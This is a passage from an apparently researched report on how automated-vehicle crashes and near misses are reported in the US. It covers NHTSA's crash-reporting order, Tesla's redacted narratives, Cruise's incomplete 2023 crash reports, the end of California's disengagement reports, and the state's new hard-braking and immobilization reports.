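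Whether Tesla broke the SGO depends on when it had notice of each crash. If a faulty module sent no data, Tesla can argue that it had no notice until it learned of the crash some other way. That argument is weaker if the data reached Tesla's servers but no program or person looked at them. NHTSA's questions about modules and unprocessed data are therefore relevant to liability as well as the repair.

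Some crashes may never be reported. NHTSA had received allegations that Tesla did not report crashes that customers had told it about, in which its driver assistance was engaged. In the September letter, NHTSA demanded a list of every such crash since August 2021. In the October version, it dropped that demand and asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits, particularly when the company's data do not support the customer's account. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. Tesla blamed that crash on a drunk driver, according to the headline of the *Independent* article that NHTSA cited, but a company cannot leave out an alleged crash because it believes the driver was at fault.

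Tesla's first answer was due on 21 November 2025. That day, the company asked NHTSA to keep marked parts of the answer from the public (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). NHTSA does not appear to have published a finding, a penalty or a decision to close the audit since then.

Late reports also distort trends. If an analyst counts crashes by filing date, a batch of old crashes looks like a sudden rise. Counting by the month of the crash makes the latest months look safer than they were until the missing reports arrive. NHTSA publishes both dates, so users can measure the delay, but only for crashes that Tesla has reported.

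Aviation regulators have begun to treat missing recorder data as a fault. The new European rules for offshore helicopters, for example, set a deadline for noticing that an aircraft has stopped sending data. The SGO has no equivalent, and a car whose module has failed looks the same in the data as a car that has not crashed.

### Fields the public cannot read

A company may claim that three fields in a crash report are confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the narrative. If the company files a proper request, NHTSA withholds the field until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim. NHTSA's investigators can still read everything, but outside researchers, journalists and the public are left with coded entries such as speed, road type and the object struck.

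Tesla has used this option far more than its rivals. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, calculated that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs. (FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is a Tesla system that also requires a supervising driver.) Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so most Level 2 reports in the national data have no public narrative. Lambert, who edits the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, acknowledges that Tesla probably also has the most miles driven with such systems.

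Tesla's stated reason for seeking confidentiality is competition. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), about material on eight crashes already reported under the SGO, Tesla argued that disclosure would reveal what its software can do, which data its cars capture and how it investigates incidents. After the *Washington Post* sued NHTSA for crash records under the Freedom of Information Act, Tesla argued in court that rivals could use the records to judge how well each software version works, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. The newspaper replied that drivers can already see which version they have.

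A federal judge in Washington largely agreed with Tesla in 2026. Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reports that the court accepted the company's hardware and software versions and its crash narratives as confidential, because disclosing them would cause competitive harm. But the court found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the ODD field would do any harm. That distinction seems sensible, because a narrative can reveal how a system works, while a yes or no about the ODD mainly shows whether someone was using the system where it was not designed to work.

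Soon after the ruling, Tesla gave up some of the secrecy it had defended. In May 2026 it refiled its reports on 17 robotaxi crashes in Austin, Texas, without redacting the narratives. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla had until then been the only ADS operator to redact every narrative. Waymo, Zoox, Avride and others were already publishing detailed accounts.

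Most of the narratives described minor crashes. In six of the 17 crashes, the Tesla was stationary when another road user hit it, including a city bus turning right and a pedicab that clipped its mirror. In others, the driving system drove the car into a metal chain across a car park entrance, a trailer hitch sticking out into the street, and a wooden pole behind the car as it reversed.

Redaction hid the cause of two crashes from outsiders. In July 2025, a robotaxi would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. In January 2026, another remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles per hour. In the redacted file, both crashes looked like the driving system's failure to see a fixed object. Engineers would fix such a failure by improving perception, but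 these crashes point to how remote operators are trained and how well they can see the street.

The change did not apply to the much larger Level 2 file. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a fatal crash on Route 55 near Vineland, New Jersey. Tesla confirmed in its report that driver assistance had been engaged, but again redacted the details.

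### Wrong labels, double entries and rebuilt crashes

Some companies filed Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the SGO. NHTSA says it is working with them to correct the records, but does not name them or give a number. The two categories have different reporting thresholds, so a few wrong labels can make either technology look more or less dangerous.

NHTSA has also changed its charts, which used to count vehicles equipped with an ADS and now count crashes by the type of system engaged. If the company did not report the type, the crash goes into a third file called "Other". The charts leave out reports whose entry for the system type refers to the narrative, and if the company has redacted the narrative, outsiders cannot tell which type was engaged.

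Duplicates arise when more than one company reports the same crash or a company updates its report. If a robotaxi's manufacturer and operator both reported a crash under the old rules, and each also filed one update, the crash appears in four rows. Each company's original and update share a Report ID, so removing repeated Report IDs leaves two rows. The Same Incident ID field links the two companies' reports, so they can be counted as one crash. NHTSA generates that link from details such as the vehicle identification number, and warns that it can fail if a company omits or mistypes the number.

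Researchers therefore have to make choices about the data before they can count crashes. In *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025) began with 2,703 rows of SGO data from 2021 to July 2024. They removed rows with repeated Report IDs and dropped any variable with more than half its values missing. They filled blanks in the remaining numerical fields with the most common value and blanks in the other fields with "Unknown". They also searched the narratives for the level of automation. They ended with 2,380 rows.

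Each step is defensible but has a drawback. Two companies' reports of the same crash have different Report IDs, so some crashes may still be counted twice. Filling a blank speed with the most common speed makes an unusual crash look ordinary. The search for automation levels works only on reports that include a narrative, and Tesla was the largest source of reports in the data. In *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used 1,477 ADS crashes, counting each incident once, and noted that the records are still being revised. Two studies that use downloads from different months may therefore disagree even if neither contains a mistake.

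Journalists start with a known crash and look for its row in the file. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle identification number, but leaves the city, month, vehicle, speed and time. Tesla logs the time in UTC, so Lambert converts it to local time before comparing it with police and press accounts. In summer, a Texas crash logged at 02:30 happened at 9:30 the previous evening. He then checks the city, the vehicle and whether anyone died.

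He used this approach on a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, which police had attributed to a medical episode. Tesla's own report recorded its driver assistance as "verified engaged" at 104 miles per hour, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash*. The match adds a fact missing from the first public account, but it does not establish what caused the crash. The police explanation could still be right, because a driver can fall ill while the system is on.

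Incomplete first reports are a milder problem, since companies are expected to update them under the SGO. The news aggregator Particle News noted in *teslas austin robotaxi pilot hits 14 crashes as reports show redactions* that one 2025 robotaxi crash was first reported as property damage only and later as a hospital case. This is probably the crash in which a safety monitor reported pain some time after another car had hit the robotaxi from behind. Such an update is a sign that the process is working. The first report is misleading only if the company already knew about the injury when it filed.

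### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did know better, and it was in a weak position with its regulators before the crash. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services, allowed Cruise to operate commercially around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders and frozen at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. Cruise agreed with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for automated vehicles, to halve its fleet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV's only formal power at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit.

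On the night of 2 October, in San Francisco, a human driver struck a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later explained in a recall filing that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, when it should have stayed put. The recall covered 950 vehicles.

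Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they briefed officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that the staff had intended to play the full video and let officials draw their own conclusions. Poor internet connections probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. The regulators left with different accounts.

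| Regulator | What Cruise first showed or told it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video call with connection problems, then written reports without the dragging | A $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 |
| DMV | By the DMV's account, video that ended at the car's first stop; by Cruise's account, the full video | Suspension of the driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| CPUC | A telephone account without the dragging, with the full video about two weeks later | A $112,500 settlement in June 2024 |

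Cruise filed the one-day and ten-day reports that the SGO then required, and both described the collision with the pedestrian but left out the dragging that followed. A bad connection cannot explain omissions from written reports. The omission from the second report matters more, because by then Cruise had had over a week to study its own recording. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and had to ask Cruise for the rest of the footage.

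Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive the regulators. The US Department of Justice took a harsher view of the written report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms. The admission is stronger evidence about the written report than Quinn Emanuel's review, which Cruise had commissioned, but the review is still useful for understanding why so many people disclosed so little.

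Besides the fine, NHTSA's settlement required Cruise to report for at least two years how many vehicles it operated and how far they drove, which the SGO does not require of any company. Cruise never regained its permit to run cars without a human driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024. The three financial penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the loss of the business.

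### Technology, incentives and candour

Much of the Level 2 data is probably missing because telemetry is limited, which doesn't require a bad motive. Reports can be late because modules break, but a company also decides whether to check that its cars are still reporting and how quickly to search the data they send. Redaction is a choice, as the practice of Tesla's rivals shows. Cruise had the recording, understood it and still filed an incomplete account. Better sensors would not have prevented that, but a rule requiring the company to submit the video with the form might have.

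There is some evidence that punishment and publicity make companies less forthcoming. In another request to NHTSA for confidentiality, Tesla warned that "nefarious actors" could use its information "to smear Tesla's brand". After the DMV learned of Pony.ai's October 2021 crash from a report, it swiftly withdrew the company's permit, even though Pony.ai had corrected the faulty code at once, according to the California State Assembly. An executive at another company could reasonably have concluded that a frank report of one bad crash might end the operation.

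Other evidence weakens this argument. Waymo, Zoox and Avride publish detailed narratives under the same rules and regulators. Tesla's redactions probably harmed it, since the public saw 17 crashes without learning that other road users had caused many of them. Cruise was fined for what it concealed, so the fines raised the cost of concealment without penalizing honest reporting. However, these cases involve few companies, and outsiders cannot tell how many awkward facts companies leave out of their detailed narratives.

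The non-punitive rule that protects airline pilots would be hard to transfer to the SGO, because NHTSA collects the reports to find defects. But a regulator can still respond more proportionately. Since April 2026, the California DMV has been able to cut a company's fleet, hours or operating area, or require a human on board, without suspending its permit. The company can ask for the restriction to end once it submits data showing how it dealt with the problem.

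## California's disengagement reports

The SGO does not require a company to report when a test driver takes the wheel in time to prevent a crash. California collected records of many such cases from 2014 to 2026 by requiring companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report every disengagement from autonomous mode.

The duty to report disengagements came with the state's first testing regulations, which the DMV wrote to carry out a 2012 law. Autoblog (2014) reprinted the regulations in May of that year and described them as a way to make sure companies tested self-driving cars safely in public. The testing programme opened in September 2014, and the DMV has since published the reports every year, according to *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (2021).

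In principle, these reports were closer to flight data monitoring than federal crash reports are. They covered events that harmed nobody, and they included the miles driven, so anyone could calculate a disengagement rate. But California set no measurable limit like those that define exceedances in flight data monitoring. A disengagement was recorded only if the car detected its own failure or a person decided that safety required a takeover, and the company then agreed that the event counted.

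### What the rule required

For cars with a test driver, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered deactivations of autonomous mode "when a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safe operation required the driver to take manual control immediately. For driverless vehicles, it covered deactivations required for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public.

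A takeover therefore counted as a disengagement in the legal sense if the system had shut down, but not if the driver was switching to manual at the end of a shift. Other takeovers were harder to classify. If a driver took the wheel because a cyclist wobbled ahead of the car, whether safety required the takeover depended on whether the car would have slowed down by itself a moment later.

Each annual report covered 1 December to 30 November and was due by 1 January. For every disengagement, the company gave the type of place (interstate, freeway, highway, rural road, street or parking facility) and whether a driver was on board. It said whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. It also described the cause, including any weather, traffic or roadworks, in language a non-technical person could follow. The report also listed the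 miles each vehicle had driven in autonomous mode each month.

The reports were a slow way to learn about problems. The public could not read about a disengagement on 1 December 2024 until 20 February 2026. A new permit holder's first report ran from the date of the permit to 30 November of the following year, so it could cover almost two years.

The form also recorded the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists this as a weakness of the data. If a company reported 30 disengagements on streets and 10 on freeways, outsiders could not tell whether its cars disengaged more often per mile on streets or simply drove more miles there.

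### What the reports left out

The rule applied only to testing on public roads in California. The California DMV's press release about the last reports, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), lists what companies did not have to include: tests on private roads or in other states, simulation, and any system below SAE Level 3. A company could therefore test its least reliable software in Arizona and bring it to California once it worked. A developer that classed its system as Level 2 driver assistance filed no reports, however often its drivers had to intervene.

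Vehicles operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to charge passengers, were exempt too. A robotaxi could therefore drop out of the data when it began carrying paying customers, even if it drove the same streets with the same software. This exemption mattered more as the industry grew. The California State Assembly credits Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the state, with 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. That is about 22 million miles a year, while all companies together reported just over 9 million test miles in the last reporting year. Some of Waymo's miles may have been test miles, but by the end the reports clearly covered less than half of automated driving in California.

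### What researchers learned

Researchers studied the reports partly because they were easy to obtain. Most published findings describe the test fleets of 2014 to 2021, and the technology has changed too much since then for the numbers to apply to current vehicles. The findings are still useful for judging what this kind of report can reveal.

Many of the studies looked for causes. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) summarises the earlier work and applies machine learning to the reports. One earlier study traced most of the difficulties to errors in perception, localization (working out where the car is), mapping, planning and control. Another, on the reports for 2017 to 2021, found that human error, system failure, surrounding vehicles and faults in the roadway could all lead to a disengagement before a crash.

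These lists do not match because the DMV never supplied categories for causes and each research team had to invent its own. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites six studies from 2016 to 2020 that did so in different ways. If a car brakes hard for a plastic bag, one team may reasonably file the event under perception, another under planning and a third under road debris, so their totals cannot be combined.

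*Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* tried to reduce the manual work by using software to extract causes and effects from the written descriptions for 2014 to 2020. It calls the reports thorough, specific and ideal for the purpose. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* says the descriptions can't be used to identify the underlying cause of a failure. An investigator needs the vehicle's logs for that, and those stayed with the company. The second view seems right. "Driver took over because the car braked unexpectedly" describes the event well enough for a layperson, but an engineer would need the recording to find out why the car braked.

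There was a clearer pattern in who initiated the disengagements. Over time, the systems initiated fewer, while drivers kept taking over at a high rate. The research reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* interprets this as a sign that people still did not trust the technology. But companies may have trained their drivers to intervene early, or the systems may have been making mistakes that they could not detect. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and the reports do not contain enough information to tell them apart.

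Companies also reported how quickly drivers took control, at least in the reports for 2015 to 2017. The DMV defined this reaction time as the time from the alert about a technology failure to the driver assuming manual control. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*, studies found an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds. By comparison, car drivers take an average of 1.13 seconds to brake, and motorcyclists take 0.60 seconds. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 80 feet in 0.85 seconds.

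The average reaction time is reassuring only about failures the car detected, because timing began when the car alerted the driver. It excludes failures that the system did not detect and the driver had to notice unaided. The average also comes from trained test drivers. Researchers expected reaction times to lengthen as drivers grew comfortable with the system, which would make takeovers riskier as they became rarer.

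Disengagements were only weakly linked to crashes. One study found an average of one crash per 178 disengagements, and found that crashes rose with autonomous miles driven, as one would expect of any vehicle. The lowest disengagement rate of any company in 2019 was 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles.

Anyone who puts these two figures together gets a very flattering answer:

76 ÷ 178 ≈ 0.43 crashes per million miles

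The ratio of 178 can't show how much safer the best company's cars were than human drivers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States in 2018, which would make the best company about eleven times safer, but the ratio used in that calculation is an average, not that company's own. More importantly, the test drivers were there to stop disengagements from turning into crashes, so the ratio describes the car and driver together and doesn't show how often the car would have crashed alone.

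The data were better suited to following one fleet over time. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used the reports from December 2017 to November 2019 to plot each test vehicle as a line, with a cross for every disengagement and a coloured segment for every month in which the vehicle was active. Marking the active months keeps a month when a vehicle was not driven from being mistaken for evidence of reliability. This analysis was possible because the reports included each vehicle's monthly mileage. However, companies changed their software from year to year and often within a year, so a falling disengagement rate could not be attributed to a particular version.

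### Why nobody could rank the companies

The number of miles a company drove per disengagement depended on at least four things besides its technology, so ranking companies by this rate does not reliably show which has the best technology.

The number of disengagements a company reported depended partly on how it read the rule. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), which describes software in the test cars of the chip maker Nvidia, quotes the legal definition but then says that a disengagement occurs the moment a driver interferes with lane keeping or cruise control. Read literally, that includes takeovers that safety did not require, so a company with the same technology and a narrower reading would have logged fewer events. After each disengagement in Nvidia's cars, the driver or another user had to fill in a survey on the reasons for it and the comfort of the ride, and the car would not return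 to autonomous mode until they submitted it.

In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 regulations, the California DMV wrote that the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the rule's text was narrower. If even the regulator described the rule inconsistently, companies are unlikely to have all applied it the same way.

After a driver takes over, a company can replay the recording in a simulator without the driver's intervention to see what the car would have done. If the simulated car stops short of a cyclist, for example, the company can argue that safety didn't require the takeover and leave it out of its disengagement report. The result depends on how the simulator predicts the cyclist's behaviour, and the company usually built the simulator. This filtering also discards near misses, which flight data monitoring would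 keep.

The DMV evidently saw this as a problem. Its *Express Terms* (2026), the modified text of the new regulations, contains an abandoned draft of a stricter rule that would have required companies to report every disengagement "irrespective of the results of simulations that predict the likelihood of crashes".

Routes also made a large difference, since an empty freeway on a dry afternoon is much easier to drive than central San Francisco at rush hour. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that developers chose their own vehicles, routes and testing strategies, so the rate reflected the test conditions as well as the system. A company could improve its rate by driving easier miles, but this would have slowed down its engineers, who find faults on difficult roads.

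The last influence on the number of disengagements was how companies instructed their test drivers. A cautious company tells drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure, while another tells them to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation. The second company will report fewer disengagements but expose the public to more risk during testing. The measure's most troubling defect is that it rewarded this riskier approach.

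An invented example shows how much these influences can distort a comparison. Fleets A and B each drive a million miles. On either type of road, A makes half as many dangerous errors as B, and the test drivers catch all of these errors.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors per 100,000 street miles | 10 | 20 |
| Dangerous errors per 100,000 freeway miles | 1 | 2 |
| Miles on streets | 900,000 | 100,000 |
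| Miles on freeways | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Takeovers that prevented harm | 90 + 1 = 91 | 20 + 18 = 38 |
| Disengagements reported | 455 | 19 |

Because of the routes alone, Fleet A needs 91 takeovers and Fleet B only 38, although A is twice as safe on every street and every freeway. Now suppose that A's drivers also make four precautionary takeovers for every necessary one, and that A reports them all, for a total of 455. B's drivers make no precautionary takeovers, and the company concludes from simulations that half of the 38 were unnecessary, so it reports 19. The published figures would be one disengagement every 2,200 miles for A and one every 52,600 miles for B, which would make the safer fleet look 24 times worse.

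Figures by road type would have removed the first distortion. The other two come from judgement, and calculations on the published data cannot correct them.

Driverless testing also made disengagement rates harder to compare over time. A car with nobody at the wheel has no test driver to take over as a precaution. If a company moves half its test miles to driverless cars, its disengagement rate will probably fall, even if the software is identical.

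### Arguments over keeping the reports

Twenty companies filed disengagement reports for 2017, and the DMV released them on 31 January 2018, as it was preparing to allow cars without a driver. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, argued in *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* that the number of disengagements showed the cars still needed a human who could take control. Automotive Testing Technology International quoted the group as saying that crash and disengagement reports give the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

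The group's inference was reasonable for a company whose drivers had to take over every few miles. But for the reasons above, having few disengagements did not show that a company was ready. Consumer Watchdog's point about the window has held up better, because without disengagement reports the public had no regular account of test cars that failed but did not crash.

A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session would have required disengagement reports from deployed vehicles as well as test vehicles, starting on 31 July 2025. The change never took effect, and the DMV confirmed in February 2026 that deployed vehicles were still exempt.

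The DMV itself first planned to expand the reports. Its abandoned draft would have required monthly reports with the time and coordinates of each event. Companies would have sorted disengagements into categories, separating failures and safety takeovers from cases where the driver simply thought it appropriate to take over or the car was about to leave its ODD. They could have omitted only planned tests and arrivals at the geographic edge of the ODD. For driverless cars, the draft listed specific events, such as blocking a fire engine or stopping on railway tracks.

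According to the DMV, companies collectively opposed this. They argued that drivers often switch the system off for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly in testing, and that this does not necessarily indicate a failure. They said disengagements had the least direct connection with safety of the measures under discussion, and warned that companies would spend a lot of effort reporting events that did not matter. The DMV accepted these comments and dropped the reports altogether, saying they had not provided meaningful safety insights.

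The industry's objection is a strong argument against using the totals to judge safety, but a weaker one for ending the reports. The old rule already excluded routine deactivations, and the draft would have put discretionary takeovers in a separate category that readers could ignore. Automatic recording could also have reduced the work of reporting. But better categories would not have made cautious and bold test drivers comparable, and companies would still have had a reason to prefer bold ones. A regulator that wants drivers to intervene freely has good grounds for not publishing a score that worsens with each intervention.

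### The last reports and the repeal

The last reports cover 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2025. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles in that period, 4.192 million of them driverless. When the California DMV published the reports, it warned that they describe each permit holder's activities and "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

The DMV announced the adoption of its new regulations on 28 April 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some provisions applied at once and others later. The DMV's list of rulemakings gives the same day as the effective date, and its explanation of the changes mentions no delay for the repeal of disengagement reporting, so that duty ended on 28 April.

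The DMV gave companies 120 days to prepare for the replacement reports, which cover system failures, vehicle immobilizations, hard braking and mileage. That put the start date at 26 August 2026. Under the old rule, the next annual report would not have been due until 1 January 2027. Companies therefore appear to have had no duty to report any disengagement after 30 November 2025, which leaves almost nine months of testing that neither series covers.

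## Driving events recorded when a threshold is passed

In 2026, California replaced its disengagement reports with new measures. One of them, a count of hard braking, is the closest road equivalent of an airline exceedance. If a test car brakes beyond a fixed limit, the company must report it, whether or not the car hit anything. Because the limit is a number, the count doesn't depend on how cautious the test driver was or whether the company thought safety required a takeover.

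### Why crashes alone are too slow a measure

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a large fleet learns little from counting them. In 2013, US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million vehicle miles. Suppose an automated fleet has driven n miles without a death, and that deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers, n must be so large that a fleet with the human death rate would have had only a 5% chance of the same record:

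e^(−λn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 ÷ λ = 2.996 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, made this calculation well known in 2016. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. If one person died during that driving, the cars would need to cover about 435 million miles instead. The company would have changed its software many times by then, so the result would apply to a mixture of old versions.

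Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and late 2025, less than a quarter of the way to 275 million. The California State Assembly counts two deaths in all the automated vehicle crash reports NHTSA has received since 2021, far too few to compare companies or software versions.

An event that happens every few thousand miles is much easier to track. A fleet that drives a million miles a month and brakes hard once every 5,000 miles will record about 200 events a month, and chance will usually move that count by about 14 (the square root of 200) in either direction. If a software update raises the rate by a quarter, the next month's count will be around 250, which is too large a jump to attribute to chance. At the death rate for human driving, the same fleet would average one death every seven and a half years.

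But this speed is useful only if the frequent event is related to the rare one. If hard braking were unrelated to fatal crashes, an operator could measure it precisely and still learn nothing about how likely its vehicles are to kill someone.

### What California now collects

California has separate rules for testing and commercial service. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires monthly reports, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires quarterly ones.

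| Measure | Testing permit | Deployment permit |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Monthly | None, except a list of the past year's events in the original permit application |
| Vehicle immobilizations | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for Levels 4 and 5 |
| System failures | Monthly, if a test driver took over | Quarterly, if the user of a Level 3 car took over |
| Miles in autonomous mode | Monthly, by vehicle and type of permit | Quarterly, by vehicle |

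The testing reports became compulsory on 26 August 2026. Deployed fleets started earlier, because their first reports cover July to September, the first full calendar quarter. A company with nothing to report must still tell the DMV. NHTSA dropped the same requirement from the SGO in 2025.

A braking event on a public road with a posted limit of 35 miles per hour or more is reportable if the driving system slows the car by at least 3 metres per second (6.7 miles per hour) and the deceleration stays above 5 m/s² for at least half a second. A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity, enough to throw an unsecured bag off a seat.

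For each event, the company reports the date and time, the vehicle identification number, and the coordinates to four decimal places, which locate the car to within about 11 metres. It also reports what kind of object the system perceived: another vehicle, a vulnerable road user, something on the road, something beside it, or no recognized object. Finally, it gives the distance to the object and the closing speed when braking began, the total speed lost, and the highest braking rate. The California DMV's *Braking Event Reporting Template* defines the highest braking rate as an average over half a second, so one noisy sensor reading cannot determine it.

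Software can fill in all of these fields. An earlier draft required companies to describe the factors behind each braking event and what they had done about it. The California DMV removed that requirement because people would have had to review the events by hand, but it can still ask about any particular incident. NHTSA had refused to collect near misses partly because of the work involved. California's form avoids much of that work but leaves out companies' explanations of the events.

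Immobilization reports are more detailed. They include how many minutes the car stood in the lane before a human drove it, what the company tried first, and how the car finally left. They also state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire or police station, interfered with an emergency scene, or stopped on railway tracks. Another field records whether several cars from one company stopped within 50 metres of each other. According to the California State Assembly, before these reports began, the DMV knew of such stops, including those during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, only from social media and the news.

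The definition of an immobilization is not entirely clear. The car must need retrieval or a human to drive it, in person or remotely. But the form also lists a command from a remote assistant, who advises the car without driving it, as a way of clearing the lane. If a robotaxi blocks a lane for 20 minutes and then moves off on such a command, one company may report it and another may not. The count also combines stoppages with different causes. In 2023 activists disabled robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, and similar protests would now be counted alongside software faults.

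A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the driving system from doing its job reliably. The company must report a failure if a test driver took over in response, and give the time, the place and a cause from a set list, explained in plain language. This requirement applies whatever the company's simulations predict, a condition carried over from the abandoned draft on disengagements. Companies have to decide what counts as a malfunction, so if the car misjudges a cyclist while every sensor and program is working normally, a company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

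### The braking rule applied

Four invented cases show how the braking rule works. In each, the car is travelling at the speed limit of 40 miles per hour (18 metres per second).

| Case | Braking | Speed lost | Time above 5 m/s² | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop for a van pulling out | 7 m/s² for 0.8 seconds | 5.6 m/s | 0.8 seconds | Yes |
| Ordinary stop at a red light | 3 m/s² for 6 seconds | 18 m/s | None | No |
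| Short jab at the brakes | 8 m/s² for 0.4 seconds | 3.2 m/s | 0.4 seconds | No |
| Gentle braking that turns hard | 2 m/s² for 1 second, then 5.5 m/s² for 0.5 seconds | 4.75 m/s | 0.5 seconds | Unclear |

At the red light, the car brakes to a stop, but its deceleration stays well below the limit. The jab at the brakes is the hardest braking of the four and might well startle the driver behind, but it ends a tenth of a second too soon to be recorded.

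Whether the last case counts depends on how a company reads the rule, which requires a speed decrease of 3 m/s "from braking at a deceleration rate that exceeds 5 m/s/s". The car lost 4.75 m/s overall but only 2.75 m/s during the hard phase, and the wording could refer to either figure. The two readings give different results only for borderline events, but these are usually much more common than events far beyond a threshold, so two companies with identical cars could report noticeably different totals.

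None of these events would be reportable on a street with a 30 mph limit. The California DMV limited reporting to faster roads because unexpected braking is more likely to cause a collision there. This makes physical sense, but much of the driving in a dense city is on slower streets, where pedestrians and cyclists are most common.

The speed limit also makes event rates misleading, because companies report only their total autonomous miles, not how many were on faster roads. Suppose two fleets each drive 100,000 miles and report ten braking events. One drives 80,000 of its miles on roads with limits of 35 mph or more, so it brakes hard once every 8,000 relevant miles. The other drives only 20,000 miles on such roads, so it brakes hard once every 2,000. The published totals would give both fleets a rate of one event per 10,000 miles. The disengagement reports had the same flaw.

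There is a smaller gap at the start of a permit. The first braking report covers the period "from 60 days after issuance". Taken literally, this leaves out a company's first two months of testing, but the DMV's explanation suggests the agency only meant to allow more time to prepare the first report.

### Only test vehicles report braking

The largest gap is the exemption for vehicles in commercial service. A company applying for its original deployment permit must list its braking events from the previous 12 months, so the DMV can examine them before it lets the company charge for rides. Once the DMV grants the permit, the company no longer has to file routine braking reports on the deployed cars.

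By September 2025, Waymo was carrying passengers on more than a million trips a month in California. Reports from those trips now cover crashes, immobilizations and miles, but include no regular measure of how well the robotaxis drive between crashes, much as if an airline analysed only its training flights.

The exemption makes some sense if the main use of the data is to decide who gets a permit. But companies keep changing their software after they get one, and a faulty update does more harm in a fleet of hundreds of cars in public service than in a few test cars. The DMV can demand information about incidents in deployed fleets, including unsafe behaviour short of a crash, but it needs some reason to ask, and routine monitoring is meant to provide one.

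In one case, California's reporting rules also cover driving in other states. Makers of heavy automated trucks may count some test miles from states such as Texas towards a California permit, but only if they also submit the reports California would have required for those miles, including reports of braking events.

### Whether near misses predict crashes

Traffic engineers call a situation in which road users would collide unless one of them reacted a traffic conflict. A common way to measure how close it came is time-to-collision, the time left before impact if both keep their present speed and path:

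time-to-collision = distance ÷ closing speed

California's form includes the distance to the object and the closing speed at the moment that triggered the braking. Dividing the closing speed squared by twice the distance gives the steady deceleration the car needed to avoid contact. If an object is 10 metres ahead and the closing speed is 11 m/s, the car has 0.9 seconds before contact and needs to slow at about 6 m/s², so braking at 7 m/s² looks right. If the object is 60 metres ahead and the closing speed is 6 m/s, the car has 10 seconds and needs only 0.3 m/s², so braking at 7 m/s² looks like an overreaction.

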